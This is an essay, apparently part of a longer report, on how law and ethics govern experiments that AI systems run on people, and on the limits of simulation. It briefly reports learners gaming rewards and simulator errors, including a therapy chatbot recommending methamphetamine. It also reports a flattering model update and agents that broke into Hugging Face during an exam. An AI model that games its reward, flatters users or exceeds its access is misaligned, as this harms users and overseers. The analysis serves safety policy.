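Doctors comparing two treatments need approval from a review board and usually the patients' consent, while a company comparing two versions of a chatbot on a million users usually needs neither. Whether these requirements apply depends mostly on who pays for the experiment and what the product is for, and much less on how much harm the experiment could do.

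### What American law covers

The Common Rule, the main American rule on research with people, grew out of the law Congress passed after Tuskegee. It requires a review board's approval and, in most cases, informed consent. But it applies only to research that a federal agency runs or funds, and it defines research as an investigation designed to produce "generalizable knowledge". Most product experiments fall outside the rule because the company pays for the test itself and wants to know which version works better on its own users, which is not obviously generalizable knowledge.

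In 2015 federal officials proposed extending their research rules to every clinical trial at institutions that receive federal research money, whoever paid for the trial. They dropped the idea from the final rule in 2017, and it would not have applied to most software companies anyway.

Privately funded drug trials must also follow rules on consent and review, because the FDA has its own for the products it regulates. The FDA's rules protect people who try an AI system only if the system is a medical device. Under American law, software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress made exceptions in 2016, including for programs that only encourage a healthy lifestyle and for some that advise doctors who can check the reasoning. A device counts as "investigational" while somebody is studying its safety or effectiveness in people. If it could seriously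 injure them, the study generally needs approval from both the FDA and a review board. For less risky devices, the board's approval is usually enough.

A trial of the blood-thinner system would almost certainly need both approvals, since the system chooses the dose and a bad dose can kill. The headache assistant that Silver and Sutton imagine is a harder case. If a company sold it as a headache treatment, it would probably be a device. A general-purpose chatbot that gave the same advice and learned from the same complaints of pain probably would not be, as long as its maker did not offer it for treatment.

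### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act applies regardless of who pays for a test. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, decide who gets public benefits, or serve as safety components in medical devices. A company can test such a system on people before selling it, either inside or outside a regulatory sandbox, a testing scheme that a public authority supervises.

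Article 57 requires every member state to set up at least one sandbox. The company and the authority agree on a plan for time-limited testing, some of which may take place in real-world conditions. A company that follows the plan in good faith avoids administrative fines under the Act but must still pay for any damage it causes. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), the aims include legal certainty and the sharing of good practice. The sandboxes are therefore designed at least as much to help companies comply as to protect the people in the tests.

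Outside a sandbox, Article 60 applies. The company must send the national authority a testing plan and register the test. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out silent approval. The test may last six months and can be extended once by another six. Qualified people must oversee it and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. After a serious incident, the company has to fix the problem immediately or suspend the test.

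The 30-day limit resembles the FDA's review of new drug trials. But a drug trial also needs approval from an ethics committee, and the AI Act leaves any such requirement to other laws.

Article 61, as reproduced in SpringLex's *Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* (2024), requires freely given, informed consent before the test begins. The company must explain the test's purpose, conditions and expected duration, and participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The company must also tell them about any "possible inconvenience", but the list of required information does not mention injury, which the Nuremberg judges would have expected a volunteer to be told about.

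The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed several of these rules:

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Each member state has a working sandbox (Article 57) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Real-world tests outside sandboxes (Articles 60 and 61) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
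| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments also widened Article 60, which originally covered only stand-alone systems, to include products such as medical devices. Other laws on testing those products still apply, including the rules for clinical studies. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the new testing provisions have applied since 2 August 2026.

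A new Article 60a lets member states permit real-world tests of AI in cars, aircraft and machinery. It keeps most of Article 60's conditions, including consent, but leaves out the requirement that people be able to reverse the system's decisions. The omission is understandable because a collision can't be reversed, but it removes the safeguard from some of the systems most likely to do irreversible harm.

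Until December 2027, a company can release a hiring tool to everyone without meeting the duties for high-risk systems, so it has little reason to call the release a test and accept Article 60's conditions. Article 60 also covers only tests run before a product goes on sale. Cursor's code editor was already on sale when it learned from its users in a two-hour cycle, and it is unlikely to count as high-risk, so that learning would fall outside Article 60.

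### Facebook, Koko and Reddit

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. It hid some cheerful posts from one group and some gloomy posts from another to test whether emotions spread through a social network. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014, in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer cheerful posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote.

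Facebook had worked with researchers at Cornell University, who applied to the university's review board for approval. The board decided that no review was necessary because Facebook had already collected the data (Mollen, 2024, *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*). Facebook did not seek an ethical review of its own. The journal's editors later published a statement of concern about consent, but noted that a private company did not have to follow the Common Rule. The law professor James Grimmelmann argued that Facebook had broken a Maryland law that extends the rule to privately funded research in that state.

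The average effect was tiny, and nobody has shown that the experiment harmed a particular person. But the average is weak evidence of how the experiment affected users who were already depressed, and the researchers had no procedure for finding them.

Koko runs an online service where people with emotional problems get supportive messages from other users. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced that Koko had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to help write messages to about 4,000 people. A helper could ask for a draft, edit it and send it. Recipients rated these messages higher than messages that people had written alone, and response times halved. But Morris wrote that Koko withdrew the feature because the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them.

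Many readers took this to mean that Koko had experimented on distressed people without their knowledge. Morris replied that everyone had known about the feature. He also argued that the test did not need formal informed consent, in part because Koko had no plans to publish the results. If he was right about the law, Koko would have had to give people more protection when sending the same messages had it planned to publish.

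The third experiment did go through an ethics committee. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Some comments were written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used a second model to guess the age, sex, ethnicity and politics of the user they were replying to from that user's old posts. In a draft paper, they reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did.

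The university's committee had called the project exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the forum's rules, which ban undisclosed AI comments. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow it. After the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, the university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews, and the team decided not to publish.

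Humans designed all three experiments, and none of the AI systems was learning from the people it reached, so the cases are evidence about the rules, not about the dangers of trial-and-error learning. The Facebook and Koko experiments fell outside the usual review. The Zurich experiment, on Reddit, went through a review by a committee that had no power to stop it, so extending the same kind of review to companies would not have helped the people on Reddit.

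### Should companies follow the same rules as universities?

Mollen considers and rejects four differences that might justify regulating academic experiments more strictly than corporate ones. Company experiments are not always safer. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, and some university research carries hardly any risk. The setting does not differ either, because both kinds of researcher work on the same streets and websites. Their goals also overlap, since universities develop commercial products and companies sometimes investigate social problems.

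Mollen finds the last possible difference, professional duty, the hardest to dismiss. Scientists paid by the public might owe the public more than companies do. But companies also rely on public roads and on the people who use their products. And if each profession could decide whether it had duties to the people it studied, the profession most willing to accept such duties would face the strictest rules. Mollen admits that this part of the argument is inconclusive.

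A separate argument is that when the rules cover one partner in a project but not another, researchers can avoid them by giving the regulated part to the unregulated partner. Mollen does not accuse the Cornell researchers of doing this on purpose, but another team could deliberately copy the arrangement.

This is a good case against the present boundary, but a weaker one for putting all experiments under medicine's rules. Mollen concedes that governments could also remove the inconsistency by relaxing the rules for universities, and that there is little evidence on whether ethics rules prevent abuse. If both kinds of research include harmless and dangerous experiments, it makes more sense to regulate experiments according to their possible harm, so that a test of two button colours doesn't need a review board, whoever runs it.

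Mollen also discusses a voluntary approach from Polonioli and colleagues (2023), who adapt four principles from medical ethics to online experiments: respecting people's choices, treating them fairly, not harming them, and trying to benefit them. They soften equipoise because few companies could satisfy a strict version of it, and they consider a test unfair when clear evidence shows that one version is better for users. They also want companies to take more care over changes that users cannot see, such as a new ranking algorithm, and over experiments that change a system's goal. Changing the goal from "clicks" to "years on the platform" is riskier than adjusting a setting.

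For enforcement, they suggest review boards that include both employees and outsiders. If the outsiders took too long, the employees could approve a test alone if they all agreed. That would prevent delays, but it would also let a company bypass outside critics by waiting. Mollen mainly objects that companies would be free to ignore the scheme. He prefers something like the AI Act, which requires companies to meet its conditions in order to sell their products.

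Most of this debate assumes that a person decides to run each experiment. In 2016, Bird, Barocas and colleagues asked in *Exploring or Exploiting?* what changes when an algorithm decides. They considered systems that experiment autonomously in areas such as transport and healthcare, and warned that some common ways of reducing the risk might not work on them. The Facebook researchers chose their question, their groups and an end date, all of which a board could have examined. A bandit algorithm that ranks posts, however, chooses a new trial whenever somebody opens the page. The engineers might not call this an experiment, nobody has to write down a hypothesis, and the trials may continue for as long as the product exists.

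### Are untested changes any safer?

Companies often change their products without testing the changes, and this rarely upsets anyone. In *Experiments and Consent*, the blogger jefftk (2019) thinks it makes no sense to object only when a company measures the results. If it would be acceptable to give everyone either of two versions, then it should be acceptable to give each version to half of them and compare. He argues that the notorious experiments of the past were wrong because of what the researchers did to people, and that leaving syphilis untreated would have been just as wrong if nobody had collected data.

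A test can also prevent a lot of harm. Suppose a company has two versions of a medical assistant for a million users, and one version gives dangerous advice to one user in 1,000, but nobody knows which. If the company picks a version without testing, it has an even chance of harming 1,000 people. If it first tries each version on 5,000 users, about five people will be harmed, and the chance that the test reveals no cases is under 1%. A rule that made the test difficult but still allowed the untested release would make people less safe.

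Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, found that many people disapprove more of an experiment comparing two policies than of either policy alone. Their 16 studies had 5,873 participants and covered nine areas, including healthcare and self-driving cars. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that the director had the checklist printed on doctors' badges, some that the director put it on posters, and others that the director randomly assigned patients to one method or the other to see which saved more lives. Participants tended to rate the experiment as less appropriate than either policy, even though there was no obvious reason to prefer badges or posters. People with more education or scientific knowledge reacted the same way.

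Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn replied in *The minimum mean paradox* (2019) that these results did not prove that anyone disliked experiments as such. People might judge an experiment by whichever of its two policies they like less. Suppose ten people rate two policies from 1 to 5. Two of them give A a 1, two others give B a 1, and every other rating is a 5. Each policy then averages 4.2. If each person gives the experiment the lower of their two ratings, four people give it a 1 and its average is only 3.4. In symbols,

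E[min(A, B)] ≤ min(E[A], E[B])

where A and B are one person's ratings of the two policies and E is the average over everyone. The experiment scores below both policies, yet nobody rates it lower than the policy they like less.

In the original studies, different people rated the policies and the experiment, so comparing the averages could not show whether people who approved of both policies still objected to the experiment. In 2020, Heck, Chabris, Watts and Meyer published five further studies in which 1,955 people each rated both policies and the experiment. Many objected to the experiment even though they approved of both policies. Mislavsky and colleagues had identified a flaw in the original inference, but part of the effect remained after the researchers corrected that flaw.

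These surveys measure what people find appropriate, not what is safe. They suggest that public anger is a poor guide to which experiments to regulate, and that it may lead companies to release changes without testing them. The case for testing still depends on two conditions that learning systems often don't meet.

jefftk's principle applies only when somebody has good reason to think that both options are acceptable. A system that explores may try an action because nobody knows much about it, such as the lethal dose among ten. The principle does not cover that trial, since no doctor would have given that dose to everyone. jefftk accepts this limit. He thinks Uber's mistake was putting a car on public roads when it was nowhere near ready for them, rather than running an experiment.

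The test also has to measure the harm. OpenAI tested its flattering GPT-4o update on a small group of users, and they liked it. In the medical assistant example, the company would miss the five injuries if it counted only how many people gave the answer a thumbs-up.

### A system that changes after approval

A drug molecule stays the same from its first trial to the pharmacy, so evidence from each phase applies to the next. A system that is still learning keeps changing, and Cursor releases a new version of Composer every five hours, which leaves far too little time for anything like a phase 3 trial.

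This weakens the analogy, because approving one version provides little assurance about later ones. A board can still approve the limits within which a system may change, such as the highest dose it may give, and require new approval before anyone widens them. Some regulators have started to approve planned updates in this way. Since nobody has tested each version before use, the limits have to be tighter and the monitoring more frequent than for a drug whose formula is fixed. The analogy fits much better if the developer freezes the system before the final trial, but the system then can't keep learning.

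### One fault and millions of people

Hurried dosing injured six men in the TGN1412 drug trial in London. A hurried software release could affect far more people, because a company can give a new policy to hundreds of millions of users almost at once.

Part of the danger is that every copy of an AI system has the same faults. Suppose 1,000 clinics each develop their own way of dosing a drug, and each has a 1% chance of adopting a bad habit that injures 100 patients. On average, ten clinics will injure 1,000 people in total. If all the clinics instead use one AI system with the same 1% chance of a fault, the average is still 1,000 people, but there is a 99% chance that the system injures nobody and a 1% chance that it injures 100,000. A long record without injuries might therefore mean only that the bad case has not happened yet.

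Small effects also add up. Kramer and colleagues pointed out that, at Facebook's size, even a much smaller effect than the one they found would correspond to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

Medicine's practice of moving from small groups to large ones is a good model here, and AI developers have a stronger reason to follow it than drug companies do. The AI Act only partly reflects this practice. A testing plan has to describe the people it will cover, and Article 60 limits how long the test lasts but sets no maximum number of participants. Software has one advantage over drugs. A company can withdraw a bad version from everyone at once, while the antibody could not be removed from the men in London. Fast withdrawal is a good reason to allow faster expansion when the harm is mild and shows up quickly, but it does not help someone who has already followed dangerous advice.

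### People who never joined

Most drug trials endanger only the people who take the drug, so researchers can ask each of them for consent. A car that learns by trial and error endangers everyone on the road, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking an exam in which the company had no part. The AI Act's consent rule also leaves out bystanders. It requires consent from the "subjects" of a test, whom it defines as people who participate, and a pedestrian does not participate in a car's test in any ordinary sense.

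Linnet Taylor argues in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that this problem goes well beyond roads. Developers are building generative AI into applications that people can hardly avoid, so there is no clear border between the test environment and the real world. She wants regulators to stop assuming that an experiment affects only one visible group. If she is right, even a company that wanted to ask for consent would often not know whom to ask.

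In medical research, the Common Rule lets a review board waive consent if asking for it would be impracticable and the research carries no more than "minimal risk", roughly the risk people face in daily life. A test car as safe as an ordinary driver might meet that standard. But Kalra and Paddock calculated that demonstrating this level of safety would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and the board would have to grant the waiver before that driving began.

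Consent is a much weaker safeguard when an AI system learns by trial and error than it is in a drug trial, because the system can harm bystanders who haven't agreed to the risk. The risk itself therefore needs stricter rules. A cancer patient may accept a one-in-ten chance of serious injury for a possible benefit, but no one can accept that risk on behalf of a stranger who gets nothing. Where consent is impossible, a public body has to decide how much risk is tolerable, as some governments do when they issue permits for test cars.

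### No natural dose

Raising the dose step by step works because, for most drugs, a smaller dose is less dangerous. A chatbot has no obvious equivalent of a smaller dose. Releasing a new version to 1% of users, which a company may regard as a low dose, reduces the number of people at risk but not the risk to each of them, because each gets the full version.

Designers can sometimes create a scale of increasing power. They might allow the blood-thinner system to change a doctor's dose by at most 5%, then by 10%, and so on. They could start an agent with read-only access to a patient's records and later allow it to send messages or place orders. Such steps are useful, but risk doesn't necessarily rise smoothly with them. An agent that can only read files can do no direct damage, but once it can also send a single email, it could leak their entire contents. Giving a system less power can also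 make it more dangerous, as with a car that is allowed to steer but not to brake.

The biggest weakness in the analogy is that AI systems have no natural equivalent of a dose, while much of early drug testing depends on raising the dose gradually. Developers still have to test the system's safety separately at each step, because good results at one step are weak evidence about the next. Drug researchers face a milder form of this problem, as when good results from single doses of BIA 10-2474 did not predict the harm from daily doses.

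### Unclear outcomes

In the Michigan trial, everyone agreed on what counted as a bad result and could see it within weeks. It is much harder to tell whether a chatbot has harmed someone by agreeing with them too often. The harm might take months to appear, and users may not report it, since the people who received flattering answers in the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues preferred them. Without an agreed measure of harm, a monitoring committee cannot count cases or apply a stopping rule.

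Medicine has dealt with a version of this problem. Doctors used to give certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs also saved lives. Two of them suppressed the irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. In the results published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on those two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

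A learning system is more likely to do this than a drug, because it searches for whatever raises its reward. If the reward is an imperfect measure of people's welfare, the system may find cases where it can raise the reward by harming people, as the simulated therapy chatbot did when it recommended methamphetamine. Rules for such systems should therefore be stricter than medicine's on one point. Before the trial starts, the developer should have to name a measure of harm that the system is not rewarded for improving, and someone other than the developer should monitor it. A company that can't name such a measure is not ready to run the trial, even if its product looks harmless.

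### Too many trials to review

A review board can spend weeks on one study. Cursor's Tab feature handled more than 400 million requests a day, and each suggestion was in a sense a small trial. A board that spent one second on each request would need almost 13 years to review a single day's requests.

Medicine solved most of this problem long ago. A review board can approve a method for choosing treatments and leave the individual choices to chance or to an algorithm. The doctors in Michigan, for example, did not ask for approval each time they drew a ball from the urn. For a learning system, the board would review the actions the system may take, how often it may explore, whom it may affect, which harms will be counted, and when the trial must stop. The board could also sort trials by risk, as Polonioli and colleagues' distinction suggests. It could let a company adjust small settings freely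 but examine any change to the system's goal.

This works only if someone can describe the possible actions in advance, which is easy for the blood-thinner system or for Tab but not for an agent with a web browser. A board might have approved "retrieve the secret answers in a cybersecurity exam" without realizing that this could include breaking into Hugging Face. For such an agent, a board can do little more than require restrictions on what it can access and ask to see how it behaved in test environments where it could not affect anyone.

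## Can simulation take the place of real people?

In a simulator, an agent's mistakes affect nobody. The blood-thinner system could give lethal doses to thousands of virtual patients and learn to avoid them. But what it learns will help real patients only if they respond to its doses much as the virtual ones did. Engineers call the difference between simulated and real behavior the simulation gap. In diabetes care, the gap is narrow enough that American regulators accept virtual patients in place of animal tests. It is much wider for chatbots, because language models that play customers or patients do not yet react as people do.

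### What a simulator has to get right

Waymo's *Simulation City* (2021), which describes the robotaxi company's simulator, says the simulator has to match the real world in what the car's sensors detect, how other road users react to the car, and the statistics of real driving. Similarly, a simulator for the blood-thinner system has to predict how a patient's blood responds to a dose, whether she starts skipping pills because they give her bruises, and how often patients like her begin an antibiotic that strengthens the drug.

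The risk from any danger is how often it arises multiplied by the chance that the system handles it badly. Suppose a simulated car has a fatal crash in one of every 100 encounters with a wrong-way driver. If a real car has one such encounter every million miles, this danger alone will cause a fatal crash every 100 million miles, which is close to the total rate for American drivers. If wrong-way drivers are ten times as common as the engineers assumed, it will cause one every 10 million miles. Engineers can simulate any number of wrong-way drivers, but they have to learn from real roads how common they are. That still takes far less driving than measuring the rate of fatal crashes directly, because in this example cars meet 100 wrong-way drivers for every fatal crash.

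*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, distinguishes two ways in which differences between simulation and reality can mislead. A simulator creates false confidence when it makes driving look safer than it is, and false alarms when it produces failures that would not happen on the road. False confidence is usually more dangerous for a system that learns, because the system seeks out actions that wrongly look good in the simulator. False alarms make it avoid actions that wrongly look harmful, which in medicine may mean that patients miss a good treatment.

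### How a learner exploits the errors

Suppose the blood-thinner system can choose among three doses, and the hospital currently uses the low one. The simulator is accurate for the low and medium doses. Doctors rarely gave the high dose, so the simulator's builders had little data on it and left out the bleeds it causes.

| Dose | Patients who do well in the simulator | Patients who do well in reality |
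|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 70% | 70% |
| High | 80% | 40% |

The system tries all three doses on virtual patients and chooses the high one. Its score in simulation rises from 60% to 80%, but the result in real patients falls from 60% to 40%. More training increases the system's confidence in this choice, and further tests in the same simulator also favor the high dose.

A search can inflate the score even if the simulator is right on average. Suppose the system compares k policies that would all help 60% of patients, and the simulator's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The average score of the winning policy is then

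60 + 5 × m(k)

where m(k) is the average of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 policies m is about 1.87, so the winner appears to help 69% of patients. For 1,000 policies m is about 3.24 and the winner appears to help 76%. Nothing has improved except the luck of the policy that came first. In practice the errors are larger for unfamiliar policies, so the winner tends to be one that the simulator's builders knew least about.

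Developers have seen learners exploit this kind of weakness. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) describes a model that generates virtual road users whose driving style engineers can adjust. An early version scored six times as high as the finished one on a measure of how well it produced slower driving, because 76% of its cars had nearly stopped. The researchers caught this by also comparing the cars' speed with that of real cars. In the finished version, the cars drove at about 95% of the recorded speed.

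### Three ways to narrow the gap

Engineers who are unsure of a simulator setting can vary it at random during training, a method called domain randomisation. In the dosing example, if they don't know how often the high dose causes bleeding, they could give each virtual patient a different bleeding risk, so that the chance of doing well on the high dose is spread evenly between 30% and 80%. The average chance is 55%, so the system now chooses the medium dose.

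This works because the range is wide enough to pull the average below 70%. If the engineers had been overconfident and varied the figure only between 70% and 90%, the system would still have picked the high dose. They also can't vary something that the simulator leaves out. If the simulator doesn't include antibiotics, the system won't learn to check for them, however much the engineers vary everything else. And if the high dose really did help 80% of patients, the system's caution would cause ten in every 100 to miss a good result.

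Fitting the simulator to real data corrects errors directly. Lambertenghi and colleagues list methods such as adjusting a virtual car's handling to match measurements, or rebuilding scenes from driving logs and crash reports. They warn that making one part of a simulation more realistic does not show that simulated and real tests will give the same result. Only 61 of the 235 studies reported more than one kind of measure, such as both what the sensors detected and whether the car crashed.

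A more basic limit of simulation is that its data come from actions people have already taken. A simulator could match every record of low and medium doses of a drug and still be wrong about a high dose. A system that searches for better policies than the existing ones will keep trying actions outside the range where the simulator fits well.

Another approach is to show people what an agent might do before it does it. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, describe a DeepMind method called ReQueST. It starts with a model of how the world changes in response to actions, learned from random behaviour or from safe demonstrations by experts. The computer uses this model to invent four kinds of behaviour:

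- behaviour whose reward it is least sure of
- behaviour it expects to earn a high reward, which can expose loopholes
- behaviour it expects to earn a low reward, which may be dangerous
- behaviour unlike anything it has shown before.

A person scores each step, and a neural network learns to predict the scores. An agent starts to act only when the person is satisfied with the predictions, and it plans ahead to earn high scores.

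In one test, the agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. During training it started far from the trap, so agents trained by older methods found the goal but never learned about the trap. When the researchers moved the starting point close to the trap, those agents usually crashed. ReQueST had generated paths through the trap during training and collected scores for them, and with enough questions its agent stopped crashing altogether. It also did better than the older methods in a simple racing game.

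Both tasks were simple test problems, and software stood in for the human judges. The method also needs an accurate model of the world before it begins, which Leike and Reddy acknowledge can be hard to get. ReQueST can teach an agent which results people dislike, but not which actions lead to them. A doctor would give a terrible score to a simulation in which the patient bled to death. But if the simulator leaves out bleeding, she will see a patient doing well on the high dose and give that a good score.

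### Virtual patients with diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Some use an artificial pancreas, in which a sensor measures glucose and an algorithm sets how much insulin a pump delivers. Too much insulin can be fatal, so finding the right algorithm by trial and error on patients would be dangerous.

The UVA/Padova simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padua, models how glucose and insulin move through the body, as well as the errors that sensors and pumps make. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the FDA accepted it in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of insulin-dosing algorithms. Its builders created 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) by drawing each one's characteristics from distributions that describe real people with diabetes. *Diabetes Technology*,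 a review, notes that a simulated day takes under two seconds, so engineers can simulate a year for one patient in about 12 minutes.

The early versions had a serious flaw: the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner, although real patients' sensitivity to insulin changes over the day. A learner trained on them would not have learned to dose differently in the morning. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that the 2017 version added these daily rhythms. The builders calibrated that version on a meal test that uses chemical tracers to follow glucose through the body, and its daily curves closely matched readings from monitors that real patients wore.

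This is good evidence that virtual patients respond to meals and insulin much as real ones do, but weaker evidence about a new algorithm that doses in ways no patient has experienced. *Diabetes Technology* states that success in simulation does not guarantee success in people, and that the simulator's value lies in testing extreme situations and ruling out poor designs. The FDA accepted the simulator in place of a stage of animal testing, but not in place of the trials on people that follow.

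Researchers now use the simulator for trial-and-error learning too. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* reports tests of a reinforcement learning system on ten virtual adults and ten virtual children. More virtual patients would make such a test more thorough but would not reveal a mechanism missing from the simulator, because all of them share the same equations. Old assumptions can also persist after researchers have corrected them elsewhere. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies for Patients* used a commercial version of the simulator that lacked daily rhythms, and acknowledged that this could limit what its multi-meal simulations showed.

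### Virtual roads

Waymo trains its driving system partly by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes a slower loop that starts on real roads. An AI model called the Critic searches records of driverless trips for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives as training examples and tests the retrained system in the simulator before release. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic also examines tens of billions of miles of simulated driving.

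Waymo's simulator needs road users who react to its car, so replaying recorded trips is not enough. In a replay, the other cars do what they did on the original trip, whatever Waymo's car does now. If Waymo's car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the simulated car behind may pass straight through it.

Simulation also needs to include dangers that a self-driving fleet has rarely or never met. In February 2026, Waymo announced a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. Engineers can describe a scene in words, or change a recorded trip to see what would have happened if the car had driven differently. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way.

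Waymo's announcement gives no figure for how closely its new simulator matches real driving. The company told the news site Axios that internal benchmarks showed its highest level of realism yet, according to *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). Waabi, a competitor, used its own test to claim 99.7% agreement between how its system drives in simulation and in reality. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the American road safety regulator, said that using simulated data both to build and to check such models would "most certainly lead to deaths". Waymo pointed to its safety record on real roads, which is evidence about its cars more than about the simulator.

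Her criticism has some force, because Waymo built its driving system, simulator and Critic from the same underlying model. If that model predicts cyclists' behavior incorrectly, the driving system and simulator could repeat the error, and the Critic could fail to flag it. But Waymo does not rely on simulation alone, and says that no amount of it can replace fully driverless experience and that simulations can smooth over the unexpected.

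More evidence is available on the separate parts of a driving simulator. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo checks whether an earlier simulator reproduces what the same software did on a test track. Simulated sensors can also be very accurate. *RealEngine* (2025) tested a different simulator by comparing the routes that driving models planned from real sensor data with those they planned from simulated data. The routes' scores differed by about 1%, but the other road users in that test did not react to the car.

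People's reactions are harder to simulate. The 2022 collision tests left out the possibility that Waymo's car swerves to avoid one driver and is then hit by another, because that would require estimating how the second driver behaves. Waymo also runs a public competition in which models see about one second of recorded traffic and generate the next eight. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* gives the leading score for realism as 0.7855, compared with 0.8330 for the real recordings and 0.3985 for road users who simply keep moving at the same velocity. The best model closes almost nine-tenths of the gap between the constant-velocity method and the real recordings. This mostly shows that virtual road users resemble people in recorded traffic over a few seconds. It is much weaker evidence of how people would respond to a car that drives in a new way.

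### Virtual customers and patients

A conversation consists almost entirely of reactions. Developers often train and test chatbots with other language models playing the user, and several studies in 2026 compared these simulated users with real people.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks from a standard benchmark. They gave the same tasks to 31 language models. For each type of behaviour, such as expressing frustration, they scored the similarity as

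100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is how often the models did it and H is how often the people did. If 20% of people complained about an error but only 5% of virtual customers did, the score would be 40. The researchers averaged scores like this with measures of how well the models predicted the agent's success and people's opinions of it. The best model scored 76.0 out of 100. Separate groups of people, compared with each other, scored 92.7.

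The virtual customers gave all their details at the start, stayed polite and quietly changed their plans when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. They also rated the agent too generously. Models that were more capable overall were not reliably better at playing users, with the partial exception of OpenAI's GPT series, so progress in AI will not necessarily make virtual customers more realistic. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or people scored between 47 and 67.

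*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of the shopping tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated attempts, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of the five. Some of the gap between zero and 30.8% may be luck, since an agent that succeeds on a task 30% of the time will fail five times in a row about once in six. The simulated success rates were also less accurate for some users than others. They were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who tested only with simulated customers would not have seen this, or that the agent served the second group worse, succeeding on 39.4% of their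 tasks compared with 50.6% for the first.

In both studies, people played a customer with an assigned goal, so neither shows how people behave when their own money is at stake. Seshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lu and others that used real online shopping sessions and also found that simulated shoppers acted quite differently from real ones.

The most direct test of whether learning transfers from simulation to real people comes from psychiatry. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small Google model to interview virtual patients. The patients revealed important facts only if the interviewer earned their trust and asked the right questions, and another language model graded the conversations. The researchers then had 32 psychiatrists play patients in 60 matched pairs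 of interviews, with one interview in each pair conducted by the trained model and the other by the original. Other psychiatrists, who did not know which model was which, preferred the trained model in 76.7% of pairs.

Training improved the model's interviews with people, but less than its interviews with virtual patients. When the same automated grader scored both kinds of interview, training raised the score by 0.34 with virtual patients and by 0.21 with psychiatrists playing patients. The trained model typically needed 16 turns to interview a virtual patient and 60 to interview a psychiatrist. Gains with virtual patients also barely predicted which cases would improve most with psychiatrists, with a correlation of only 0.14 between the two.

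Results on the relationship with the patient were mixed. The psychiatrists who played patients reported better rapport and more empathy. But the independent graders found statistically significant gains in 17 of 18 clinical skills, and the exception was fostering the relationship, even though alliance and communication had improved most in simulation.

The trained model also failed to send virtual patients to urgent care in 12.9% of 256 scenarios that the researchers designed to be difficult, down from 30.5% before training. Neither figure estimates how often this would happen in a clinic, because nobody knows how common such cases are there. The study involved no real patients, and Schmidgall and colleagues say the remaining failures need fixing before any take part.

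Virtual patients also tend to vary less than real ones. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models playing psychiatric patients with real people who had the same total score on a symptom questionnaire. One real person might sleep terribly and feel no guilt, while another with the same total sleeps well and feels very guilty. On most questionnaires, the virtual patients reported nearly every symptom at a middling level, and they varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real people. Larger models and more detailed instructions helped only somewhat. Giving the models real patients' symptom profiles also reduced the problem, but this requires data from real patients.

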